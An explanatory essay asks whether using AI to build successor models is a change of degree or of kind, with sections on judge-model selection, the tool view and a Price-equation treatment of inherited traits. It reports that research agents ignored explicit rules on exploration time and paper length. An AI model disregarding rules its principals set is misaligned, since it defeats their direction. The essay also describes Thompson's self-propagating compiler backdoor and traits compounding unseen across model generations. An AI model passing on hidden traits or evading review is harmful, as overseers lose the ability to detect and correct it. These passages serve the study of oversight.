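# Whether AI-assisted model development is a change of degree or of kind

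## How a model is built and what "degree" and "kind" can mean

AI-assisted model development is the use of existing AI systems to help build new ones. Companies that make large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use them to write code, sort training data, grade answers and run experiments for the next model the company trains, its successor. A few years ago people did nearly all of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company's staff merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. (An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as a code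 editor.)

People who follow AI-assisted model development closely disagree on whether it is a change of degree, meaning the same engineering done faster, or a change of kind. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "kind" has several meanings here. These meanings are easier to tell apart once one knows where in the process decisions are made.

### The steps and their decisions

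The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the usual order of development and notes that most companies disclose little about how they carry it out. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole development process for a model family smaller than the leading commercial ones. Unusually, the researchers, at the Allen Institute for AI, also published every dataset and intermediate version.

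Building a model starts with text, mostly from the internet. Developers decide what to keep, removing duplicates and harmful material and adjusting the balance between subjects. They used to do this with filters that engineers designed and examples that workers labelled by hand. The Olmo team cleaned its sources down to a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It then drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool, repeating some of the documents it rated highest.

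In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict that text. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, so developers don't train several full-size versions and keep the best. Research scientists instead choose the model's size, data and settings beforehand by training small trial models, in the hope that what helps those will also help the large one. The largest Olmo trial models had 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest finished version had 32 billion. Trial models this small often score no better than chance on mathematics and coding tests, so the team also had to choose substitute measures. It grouped its tests by running a clustering program on 23,000 scores, then set the cut-off and moved a few tests by hand. People and programs were therefore already making many of these choices together before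 anyone used a language model to make them.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it through post-training. They first show it worked examples, then have it produce its own answers and give each a reward, a score that training pushes the model to increase. Someone must decide what earns a reward. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. For most other tasks, human raters compared answers under the developer's instructions. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held with AI company staff, academics and officials. According to the report, judge models, which are language models that score or rank material in place of a person, are already used "at massive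 scale" for filtering training data, safety training and grading solutions. One participant from a leading company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments in which future models would earn their rewards.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Researchers used to choose the tests and decide what counted as passing, but AI models now do some of this work too. For example, when Anthropic publishes the rate at which Claude succeeds in coding sessions, another Claude has judged whether each session succeeded.

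Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different times or from parallel runs, and the team has to pick one to continue from. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates (how big a correction the model makes at each step) side by side in one stage, and after the first release they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1. A team also has to decide how to judge which checkpoint is best. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge an intermediate checkpoint by how well it supports the training still to come. Their method skips training examples that the model already fits well. On the smaller Olmo 3 model, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by up to 17 percentage points. A team that ranked checkpoints only by their current scores could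 discard the better starting point.

Then someone decides whether to release the model. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework*, an internal safety advisory group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats deployment inside the company as a separate stage before public deployment. Internal release may be more important here, since Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI research before the public sees them, which means a model can start helping to develop other models at that stage. A decision about whether to proceed can also come earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

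People still make the highest-level decisions in this chain. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its staff choose the research goals, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, halt or release a system. The company also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This fraction is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured it in tokens. A recommendation to abandon a line of research can fit in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines.

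### Selection

Every step involves selection, which means keeping some candidates (documents, answers, experiments, checkpoints) and discarding others, so that the kept ones shape the successor. The selector is whoever or whatever chooses.

Suppose a gardener saves tomato seed every autumn from the largest fruit, as the garden's owner has asked. Several fruits are usually about equally large, and among those the gardener tends to pick the ones that ripened first. After ten years, without the gardener altering any plant, the tomatoes are large, but they also ripen early, which the owner never asked for.

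The size of the tomatoes comes from the owner's criterion and the earliness from the gardener's habit. When a language model does the selecting, the counterpart of the earliness is AI-shaped selection, which is the effect on a successor's traits that comes from the choosing model's own dispositions and not from the criterion humans set. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as scoring longer answers higher, and implies no wish or plan. It can affect the result only if the criterion leaves the selector some choice. If the owner had weighed every fruit and demanded seed from the heaviest, the gardener's habit would have made no difference.

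### Two views of the change

On one view, which Toner and colleagues summarise as "a mundane extension of existing software tools", nothing fundamental has changed. Programmers moved from machine code to modern programming languages, and accountants moved from paper to spreadsheets. Each time, the tool took over work that used to need a person, but people still decided what the work was for. Similarly, a judge model that sorts a billion documents applies a developer's standard faster than a team of human raters could, and the developer can change that standard at any time. On this view, one person can now direct more work.

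On the other view, the same facts are the start of a feedback loop in which better models help to build still better ones. The idea goes back at least to the "intelligence explosion" that the early computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964. Most discussion of the loop concerns capability and speed, but other traits could also be passed on if a model that picks data, rewards and experiments leaves some of its own tendencies in its successor, and the successor then does the same for the next model. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour that departs from what their developers intended) compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

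The workshop participants could not agree on what evidence would decide between rapid and slow progress, because each camp could explain results that seemed to count against it. Those who expected a plateau could say that the tasks automated so far were the easiest to specify, while those who expected acceleration could blame any bottleneck on poor software tooling that would soon improve. Their disagreement was about pace, which is a separate question from whether the selector's dispositions reach the successor. Someone could therefore be right about a plateau and still be wrong to think that models are merely tools.

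### What a change of kind could be

The most familiar meaning of "a change of kind" is a jump in some measured quantity. One candidate comes from a task Anthropic gives each new model, which is to make the training code of a small AI model run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

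A sudden jump is unreliable evidence of a change of kind, partly because it can depend on the measure used. Suppose a test problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the model solves 0.1% of problems. At 70% per step it solves about 3%, and at 90% about 35%. The model's skill at each step improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem with their trial models and switched to a smoother measure, based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. A jump can also be real without changing who makes the decisions. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 (the company says this overstates the gain in productivity), but the engineer still directed and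 reviewed the work.

A change of kind can also be a new causal structure, in which the chooser is a product of the process and its dispositions affect what it chooses. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, have long compiled their own next versions, so a tool that helps make its successor is not new. But a correct compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, which leaves little room for dispositions to affect the result. A judge model told only to keep the well-written documents leaves much more room. The full structure is common among people, as when professors choose the next professors, but it would be new in a tool.

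"Kind" can also refer to control, meaning a change in which methods still let a developer get the model it intended. These methods include reading the code, checking a sample of the labels, and rerunning a suspicious experiment. They can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's dispositions. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck simply because there is so much more code. Dispositions would add a different problem, because a second model is a weak check on the first if both have similar dispositions.

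A new causal structure can appear, and methods of control can be lost, without any sudden jump, as epidemics show. The reproduction number of a disease is the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. Suppose it rises gradually over a season from 0.98 to 1.02. At the lower value, 1,000 cases lead to 980 in the next round, and at the higher value to 1,020. Chance alone moves the counts by more than that, so nobody looking at a chart would notice the change. But if each value held for 100 rounds, leaving immunity aside, the 1,000 cases would shrink to about 130 at the lower value and grow to about 7,200 at the higher.

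The causal structure was in place well before the reproduction number reached 1, because cases had been producing new cases since the first local infection. Crossing 1 changed which measures work. Below 1, infected travellers sustain the outbreak, so it dies out if officials stop them at the border. Above 1, the outbreak keeps growing even after the border closes, and officials need a measure that cuts transmission.

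In model development, the infected travellers are faults that people introduce, for example through a badly written grading guide, and local transmission is whatever a model passes on through its choices. A developer can correct the guide and wait if a trait weakens with each generation, but correcting the guide is no longer enough if the trait grows stronger. Each trait would have its own reproduction number, quite possibly far below 1 for most traits, and a chart of research output would not show any of these numbers.

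### The heap

A common reply is that automation arrives one small task at a time, so there is no point at which its nature changes. This argument has the same form as an old puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. Philosophers still argue about which step fails, but hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, because a single grain and a dune plainly differ.

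Applied to AI development, the argument proves too much. If automating one more decision never changes the kind of process involved, then a company with no people in it, whose models design and train their successors unsupervised, is also just using tools. But if we start from that company and hand decisions back to people one at a time, the same argument implies that a researcher with a spellchecker is a case of AI building itself. The blurred boundary therefore can't support either the view that the change is one of degree or the view that it is one of kind.

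The threshold between human and model decisions is hard to place because there are many intermediate cases. The method of Malladi and colleagues is already a borderline case, because people wrote the rule for skipping examples, but which examples it skips depends on what the model has learned so far. Small steps lead from there to a judge model with a detailed checklist, then to one with a one-line instruction, and then to a model that writes the instruction. Societies often handle such cases by fixing a number, such as the age of adulthood, which works because everyone agrees on how to count years. Decisions in model development have no agreed unit to count, and one choice about the reward may matter more than ten thousand lines of code.

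The epidemic threshold is hard to apply for a different reason. It is exactly 1, but officials have to estimate the reproduction number from noisy counts and may learn only later which side of the threshold they were on. A threshold for AI development could be hard to apply for either reason. If it depends on how much of the choosing people have handed over to AI, someone will have to draw the line by convention. If it depends on whether a trait grows or fades from one model to the next, the difficulty will be measuring that change.

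## The case that AI remains a tool for human-chosen goals

Many people who build or study AI systems think that the choices that matter are still human ones, however much of the work models now do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People decide what an AI system should achieve, and they set the test that a result has to pass.
2. The system searches for a result that passes the test.
3. Earlier tools also helped to build their own successors, and they remained tools.
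4. So AI has changed the speed and scope of model development, but not who determines what comes out of it.

This argument can hold even if AI is very capable. Someone who asks a route planner for the quickest way to the airport leaves the entire search to the planner but still chooses the destination. A much better planner would find quicker routes, perhaps along roads the driver doesn't know, but they would all end at the airport. Evidence that AI systems work far faster than people, or find solutions that surprise them, is therefore consistent with the argument, while evidence that a system's own tendencies affect the goal would count against it.

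### Tools that helped to build their successors

In 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the programming language Lisp in Lisp. They first ran it inside an existing interpreter, a program that executes source code directly but slowly, and had it compile its own source code. The compiled version could then compile later versions of the compiler.

The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, repeats this step as a check. Another compiler first turns GCC's source code into a working copy of GCC. That copy compiles the same source code into a second copy, which compiles it into a third. The first copy may be slow or bulky because the other compiler generated its machine instructions. But if it works correctly, it generates the same instructions as any other working copy of GCC would, so the second and third copies should match. If they don't, the build stops with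 an error. The other compiler's effect on the instructions disappears after one generation, which in the epidemic comparison is a reproduction number of zero.

Chip design has a similar loop, since engineers lay out new chips with software that runs on older ones. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes a neural network at Google that learned to place the large blocks of a chip. Its reward formula penalised long wires and crowded ones. Google then used the method for several generations of the chips on which it trains its AI models. Other researchers dispute whether it beats conventional layout software, but an AI system still helped to shape the hardware for later AI systems. If the network had tended to place blocks in one corner of the chip, those later systems would have behaved the same, because a correct chip gives the same answer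 to a multiplication wherever its memory is.

Automated architecture search is closer to the present case because a program chooses part of an AI model's design. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le trained one network to propose designs for others. They trained each of the 12,800 proposed networks, measured its accuracy on held-out images, and used that accuracy as the proposer's reward. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found that a random search did about as well as leading methods on two standard benchmarks. Much of the success had come from the people who chose the range of permitted designs. If a random selector gets similar results, the trained selector's tendencies can't have mattered much, at least for accuracy, which was what everyone measured.

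AI companies now talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successors that are even better at building successors. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote, the Princeton University computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argued that a company could announce this without having done anything very new. A language model might suggest many changes to a model's architecture or data, and a program might then test them all and keep those that helped. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix before training). At the other extreme, a system would replace the creativity of the worldwide research community.

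METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it to mean so many different things. Some writers apply it whenever a model's capabilities help produce better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for development without people. Recursive self-improvement has already begun under the loosest meaning, but we can infer little from that alone about whether AI is still a tool.

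### Searching for means

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, fits the tool view about as well as any system could. A user gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score. Google's Gemini models then propose edits. AlphaEvolve scores every edited program, stores the results, and includes some of the better programs in its next request to Gemini. After many rounds the best program can look very different from the original, but AlphaEvolve still scores it with the evaluator the user wrote.

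*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how Google used the system of that name to improve code that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying huge grids of numbers, which a chip has to split into smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grids. Engineers had written rules for choosing the size. The team collected grid shapes from real use, had AlphaEvolve search for better rules on half of them, and tested the result on the other half. The new rules made the operation 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The search took days, compared with months for engineers. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

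In this case a model did help to make its successor, but its tendencies had almost no way to affect what the successor was like. Whichever tile sizes Gemini tended to choose, multiplying two grids of numbers gives the same result apart from tiny rounding differences. The next Gemini was roughly the model it would have been anyway, but its training took about 1% less time.

Even in AlphaEvolve, the line between what people decide and what the AI decides is somewhat blurred. Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to capture in a formula, so Novikov and colleagues let users add grades from a language model. A user who does this still chooses simplicity as a goal but leaves the model to judge which programs are simple.

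Anthropic's speed-up test, in which the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times, has the same structure without that complication. Claude rewrites the training code, runs it, times it and tries again, and every version has to pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic warns against reading the results as real-world training speedups, since they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code left. By comparison, AlphaEvolve cut total training time by 1% when it worked on code that specialists had already tuned.

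Comparing one Claude model with another is safer. On that comparison, the speedup grew about seventeenfold in eleven months while the goal stayed the same. But the test can't show that people set the goals in ordinary work, because Anthropic designed it with a fixed goal.

Some evidence about ordinary work comes from inside the company. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to solve the problem and gave it access to the machines, with very little explanation. The engineer set the goal, and Claude worked out the method. It tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

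Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much larger sample, about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people worked with Claude's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

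People who knew more about the task got more work from Claude with each instruction. Claude typically took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Novices reached a verified success (one with hard evidence, such as passing tests) in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. We would expect this pattern if human direction still matters to the result.

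Claude still made the other 30% of the planning decisions, and the sample has gaps. Anthropic left out sessions that run without a person taking part, which it says are a substantial share of use. People presumably make the smallest share of decisions in those sessions. The users came from all sorts of occupations, so the averages describe coding in general rather than model training. The method also weights every decision equally, so a session can count as mostly human-planned even if Claude made the one planning decision that mattered.

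Dividing decisions into "what" and "how" is also difficult because the division depends on whose goals are considered. Anthropic describes how its staff move up from fixing an export button, to investigating why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what the team should build next quarter. Finding the cause of the slow network is a goal for the engineer assigned to it, but a means for the manager who wants a faster product. Similarly, a developer who wants a more helpful model could treat the choice of training data, and even of the reward, as part of the "how". People could then keep every decision about goals while models made the choices that shape the successor.

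### Why people might stay at the centre

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known recent statement of the tool view. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should think of AI as a tool they can and should keep control of, not as something like a separate species. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. Their view is partly a description of current AI, partly a prediction and partly advice, and the advice could be good even if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

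Much of the prediction concerns the wider economy, where Narayanan expects AI's effects to arrive about as slowly as those of electricity. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little until they had reorganised the whole factory, which took about 40 years. The part about human work in the meantime is more relevant to model development. In software, people decide what to build, write the code, test it, maintain it and answer for it. Narayanan estimates that writing the code was only about a third of this work to begin with, and that AI is compressing mainly that third.

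The keynote compares this to what engines did to shipping. A rowing boat's crew steer while they row. Once ships had engines, they took on specialists whose whole job was to work out where to go and how to get there. Narayanan expects AI researchers to shift similarly from building models to evaluating them.

This argument depends heavily on people continuing to do the evaluation, as Narayanan accepts. The keynote calls automated peer review a trap because researchers who let AI judge their papers would give it control over the direction of progress. The same reasoning applies inside AI companies, where judge models already do some of the evaluation. Unless those models only apply standards that people have set, some of that control has already passed to AI.

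In a September 2026 note, Narayanan added a reason to expect people to stay involved. People can hand a piece of work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task, but the work between tasks always includes some that is essential and hard to formalise, so even automating 100% of tasks would leave a human bottleneck. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people points at which they can oversee the process. Although a leading defender of the view that AI remains a tool, Narayanan concedes that human control could break down in a closed loop without such points, and suggests that regulators should pay more attention to that possibility than to limits on computing power.

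In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, along with thousands of dollars of credit and six days to work. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded what the agents produced and rejected both attempts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the agents proposed some directions the graders found impressive, but soon dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. It also reports that the agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats, and that in both runs they spent less than half of their budget for model use.

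Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. The result also describes agents from mid-2026 and could change with the next models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the experiment regularly. One finding fits the tool view poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be, so the agents did not meet goals that people had stated.

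In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the Olmo models, agrees that models now help to improve their successors, but he expects friction to offset enough of the gains that progress will look more like a straight line than an explosion. One source of friction is that agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Improving that one number doesn't reliably make the model more useful. Another is that senior staff decide which projects get computing power, and Lambert doubts that they would hand billions of dollars' worth to AI models working alone.

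Adding more agents also helps less and less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some people can use thirty or forty, but few could come up with 300 tasks a day. The agents are so similar that they tend to arrive at the same solutions. Lambert treats this similarity as something that slows progress, but it also means that the agents' shared tendencies affect which ideas people test, which is closer to the opposing view than to the tool view.

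Toner and colleagues describe two models of the future in which people remain central. One is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Narayanan estimates that coding is a third of software work, so making it 100 times faster would make the whole job only about 1.5 times faster. If AI could do 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole would still be only about 9 times faster, because people would do the remaining tenth at the old speed.

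The other is the expanding-pie model, in which each time AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. People's work keeps growing in new directions, rather than being limited to what AI leaves over, as it is under Amdahl's law. Development could then become very fast with people still at its centre. The shift towards evaluation that Narayanan describes would be an example.

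Both models are about pace and whether people are still needed. Neither guarantees that people have influence, since a person can be the slowest part of a process without affecting what it produces. Toner and colleagues give two examples of work that might be hard to automate, which are coming up with new research programmes and operating data centres. Someone who thinks up a research programme helps to decide what the successor will be like, whereas someone who keeps the cooling running can delay the successor by a month without affecting its character.

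### What a compiler can pass on

Even a compiler may leave traces of itself in the successor it builds, although GCC's build process seemed to show that a tool can avoid this. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson began with a harmless case. Programmers writing in C can type `\v` for a character called the vertical tab, and the compiler has to turn this into the character's code number, 11. Someone first has to write 11 into the compiler's source code. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the new compiler already supplies the right number. The source code then no longer contains the number, but every compiler built from it does, because each gets the number from the compiler used to build it.

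Thompson then showed how to hide a back door in the same way. One added piece of code makes the compiler insert a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. A second makes it insert both pieces whenever it compiles a new version of itself. After compiling the modified compiler once, the attacker deletes both pieces from the source. Anyone who reads the source code of the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong, but recompiling both programs will reinsert the back door. Comparing a second and third copy of the compiler, as GCC's build does, wouldn't help, because both would contain it.

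David Wheeler published a practical check in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 doctoral thesis. It needs a second, independent compiler, which can be slow or old as long as it doesn't contain the same back door. This second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program then compiles the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains only what its source code specifies, the final program should match it bit for bit. Wheeler tried this on GCC, among others, and got an exact match.

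Thompson's lecture supports the opposing view on one point by showing that a tool can pass a property from generation to generation with no trace in anything people read. Reviewing all the code that models write would therefore not rule out inheritance. But in both of Thompson's examples, a person planted the property. Compilers don't acquire tendencies of their own, whereas selection shaped by AI could give models tendencies that nobody planted.

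Wheeler's check supports the tool view because it lets people detect this sort of inheritance and treat it as a fault. It works because the source code determines exactly what the compiler should produce, so a mismatch means something has gone wrong. But two judge models with the same loose instructions may keep different documents without either making a mistake, and there is no correct selection to compare them with.

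### Whether the goal settles the outcome

The argument for the tool view therefore works only if the stated goal determines the outcome, a premise that is usually left out. More exactly, any two results that pass the test equally well must be interchangeable in every way people care about. Where this is true, it doesn't matter which result an AI system finds, so the system's tendencies don't matter either.

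The premise holds for Gemini's tile sizes, since the differences between rules that pass the test don't affect the next model's behaviour. It also holds for compilers, unless someone has tampered with them. It is much less obviously true when the system chooses documents, rewards or experiments. Suppose a developer asks for training data that raises a model's score on a mathematics test. Two datasets might raise the score equally, but if one is full of wordy, confident explanations and the other of short, cautious ones, the models trained on them might write quite differently.

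A defender of the tool view can reply that a developer who cares about wordiness should add it to the test. This works for any tendency that someone has noticed and can measure, and each addition leaves fewer choices to the system. But developers often use a judge model because they can't write the standard as a program, so they can't specify everything this way. For that kind of work, whether the goal determines the outcome depends on how much the instructions leave open and on whether the model's choices consistently lean the same way.

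## How a model's choices act as selection on its successor

People who see a change of kind can accept most of the case for the tool view. They argue that when a goal leaves choices open, a model's leanings could give its successor traits that nobody asked for. The successor then makes such choices for the model after it.

Animal breeding provides good evidence that selection can change traits the selector wasn't aiming at. It is much less certain whether such changes build up from one model to the next, and simple arithmetic shows what that depends on.

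### Unconscious selection

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin contrasted two ways of changing a breed. Methodical selection starts from a definite aim. Sir John Sebright, who bred pigeons, used to say that it took three years to produce any given feather and six to get the head and beak. Unconscious selection happens when people simply breed from the best animals they have. Someone who keeps pointers does this without any wish to alter the breed, but Darwin had no doubt that centuries of it would alter the breed anyway. The English pointer had changed so much that one traveller had seen no native dog like it in Spain, where its ancestors came from. (Breeders had apparently also crossed it with foxhounds, so it isn't a pure example.)

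Two flocks of Leicester sheep are a clearer example. Their owners, Buckley and Burgess, both started with sheep from the stock of the eighteenth-century breeder Robert Bakewell, and for more than fifty years neither bred them with sheep from any other stock. By the end, the flocks looked like two different varieties. Darwin, who took the case from the agricultural writer William Youatt, wrote that the breeders could never have expected or even wished for this result.

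Nobody ran this as an experiment, and the farms presumably differed in pasture and weather. Chance alone can also change a breed in a small flock. Still, both men started from the same stock and wanted good Leicester sheep, so an obvious explanation is that they differed in what they counted as a good sheep.

"Unconscious" here means only that the breeder had no plan for the breed, so the idea carries over to a judge model.

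Darwin also made an observation that supports the tool view. Varieties of heartsease, a garden flower, differ greatly in their flowers but very little in their leaves, and the reverse is true of cabbages. Growers had selected for one part of each plant, and the rest had mostly stayed the same. Darwin did expect some change elsewhere, because traits tend to vary together, but we shouldn't expect every trait of a successor to change. The traits most likely to change are those that affect the selector's choices, whether or not the instructions mentioned them.

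### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that biologists use to separate the exact effect of selection from everything else that changes a population. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) sets out the equation for any two groups with links between them, which biologists usually call parents and offspring.

In model development, the parents could be a pool of candidate documents and the offspring the documents that a judge keeps. Let *z* be some trait of a document, such as its length. Each document also has a weight *w*, which is its share of the kept set divided by its share of the pool. If the judge keeps one document in ten, every kept document has a weight of 10 and every discarded one a weight of 0, so the average weight is 1. Price's equation is then:

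change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the covariance of weight and trait. It equals the average of the product *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive if the kept documents have more of the trait, on average, than the pool. Biologists also call it the selection differential (*Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*).

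E(*w*Δ*z*) is the transmission term. Δ*z* is the change in the trait between a candidate and whatever results from it, and E is the average over all candidates. The weight *w* is zero for discarded candidates, so only the kept ones contribute.

Suppose a pool holds four documents of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and a judge keeps the ones with 200 and 400. The weights are 0, 2, 0 and 2. The average of *w* times *z* is (400 + 800) / 4 = 300, and the pool's average length is 250, so the selection term is 50 words. If an editor then cuts 20 words from each kept document, the transmission term is −20. The average length therefore rises by 30 words, from 250 to 280.

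The proof starts with the new average, which is the average of *w* times the new trait value, *z* + Δ*z*. Multiplying out gives the average of *wz* plus the average of *w*Δ*z*. Since the average weight is 1, subtracting the old average of *z* turns the first term into the covariance of *w* and *z*. The proof doesn't involve genes, so researchers have also used the equation outside biology. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, for example, applies it to language and notes that it covers learning and culture as well as genetics.

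Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the transmission term includes every cause of change other than selection, even a lightning strike. In model development, it includes all of training if we follow the trait from the kept documents to the successor's behaviour. A successor that learns from long documents may write long answers, slightly longer answers than before, or answers of the same length as before, and only experiments on how traits pass through data can show which.

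Some biologists dismiss the equation as a tautology. As Frank and Gardner both report, van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone learning the game needs to know. The equation can't predict how far a judge model will change its successor, but it specifies what we would have to measure.

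### Separating the criterion from the selector

If better explanations tend to be longer, a judge that only follows the developer's instruction to select good explanations will keep examples that are longer, on average, than those in the pool.

To separate this from the judge's own leanings, imagine a perfectly obedient selector, which applies the human criterion exactly and draws lots wherever the criterion doesn't decide. Let *h* be the weight that this selector would give each document on average over many such draws. Covariances add up, so the selection term splits exactly into two parts:

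Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(*h*, *z*) + Cov(*w* − *h*, *z*)

Cov(*h*, *z*) is the part due to the human criterion, and Cov(*w* − *h*, *z*) is the part due to the selector's own leanings. When the selector is a model, the second part is AI-shaped selection at that step. AI-shaped selection on the successor is whatever remains of that part after training.

In the tomato example, if large fruits don't generally ripen earlier, Cov(*h*, *z*) for earliness is zero, so the whole shift comes from the gardener's habit.

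An AI judge skews selection only when it has a consistent bias. A judge that occasionally misreads a document will keep some poor ones, but if the misreadings are unrelated to length, the average length will stay about the same.

Selection also requires the candidates to differ. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the best-fit line of weight against trait. If every document in the pool had the same length, a judge's preference for long documents would have no effect. Developers can therefore remove the effect of this preference by cutting the candidates to a standard length before judging.

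The weak point of the definition is *h*, because two developers could derive different obedient selectors from the same loose instruction and so attribute different amounts of the shift to the judge. The split is exact only once someone has decided what the criterion requires. Nobody can build a perfectly obedient selector for a standard like good writing, so any estimate has to come from comparing real selectors with each other.

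### A judge that is almost right

This example uses invented numbers. Each candidate document has a quality *q* and an unrelated trait *z*, such as wordiness. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a document with *z* = 1 is wordier than about 84% of the pool. The developer cares only about quality, but the judge scores each document as *q* + 0.2*z*, and the developer keeps the top 10% by score.

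The judge favors wordiness only slightly, giving it a fifth as much weight as quality. The standard deviation of the score is √(1 + 0.2²), or about 1.02, so the score's correlation with quality is 1 / 1.02, or about 0.98. The judge would therefore do very well when checked against expert ratings.

Keeping the top-scoring tenth of a normal distribution raises the average score by 1.755 standard deviations. The average of any other trait rises, in its own standard deviations, by 1.755 times its correlation with the score, as long as the two are jointly normal, as they are here. Quality, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the score, therefore rises by 1.72 standard deviations, while wordiness, with a correlation of 0.196, rises by 0.34.

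A perfectly obedient selector would have raised quality by 1.755 and left wordiness unchanged. The whole shift in wordiness is therefore due to AI-shaped selection. This selection reduced the possible gain in quality by only about 2%, so a developer who looked only at quality would see almost nothing wrong.

Reading a sample wouldn't help much either. About 64% of the kept documents are wordier than the pool's median, compared with 50% before selection. A sample of 20 would contain about 13 of these wordier documents on average, but a judge with no preference for wordiness would still produce 13 or more in about 13% of such samples. A script that counted the words in every document would find the shift immediately, but someone would have to know to count words.

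The correlation of 0.98 can't reveal the problem, because a harmless judge could have the same correlation. Suppose we replace 0.2*z* with random noise of the same size, drawn afresh for every document. The correlation with quality is still 0.98 and quality still rises by 1.72, but wordiness doesn't change.

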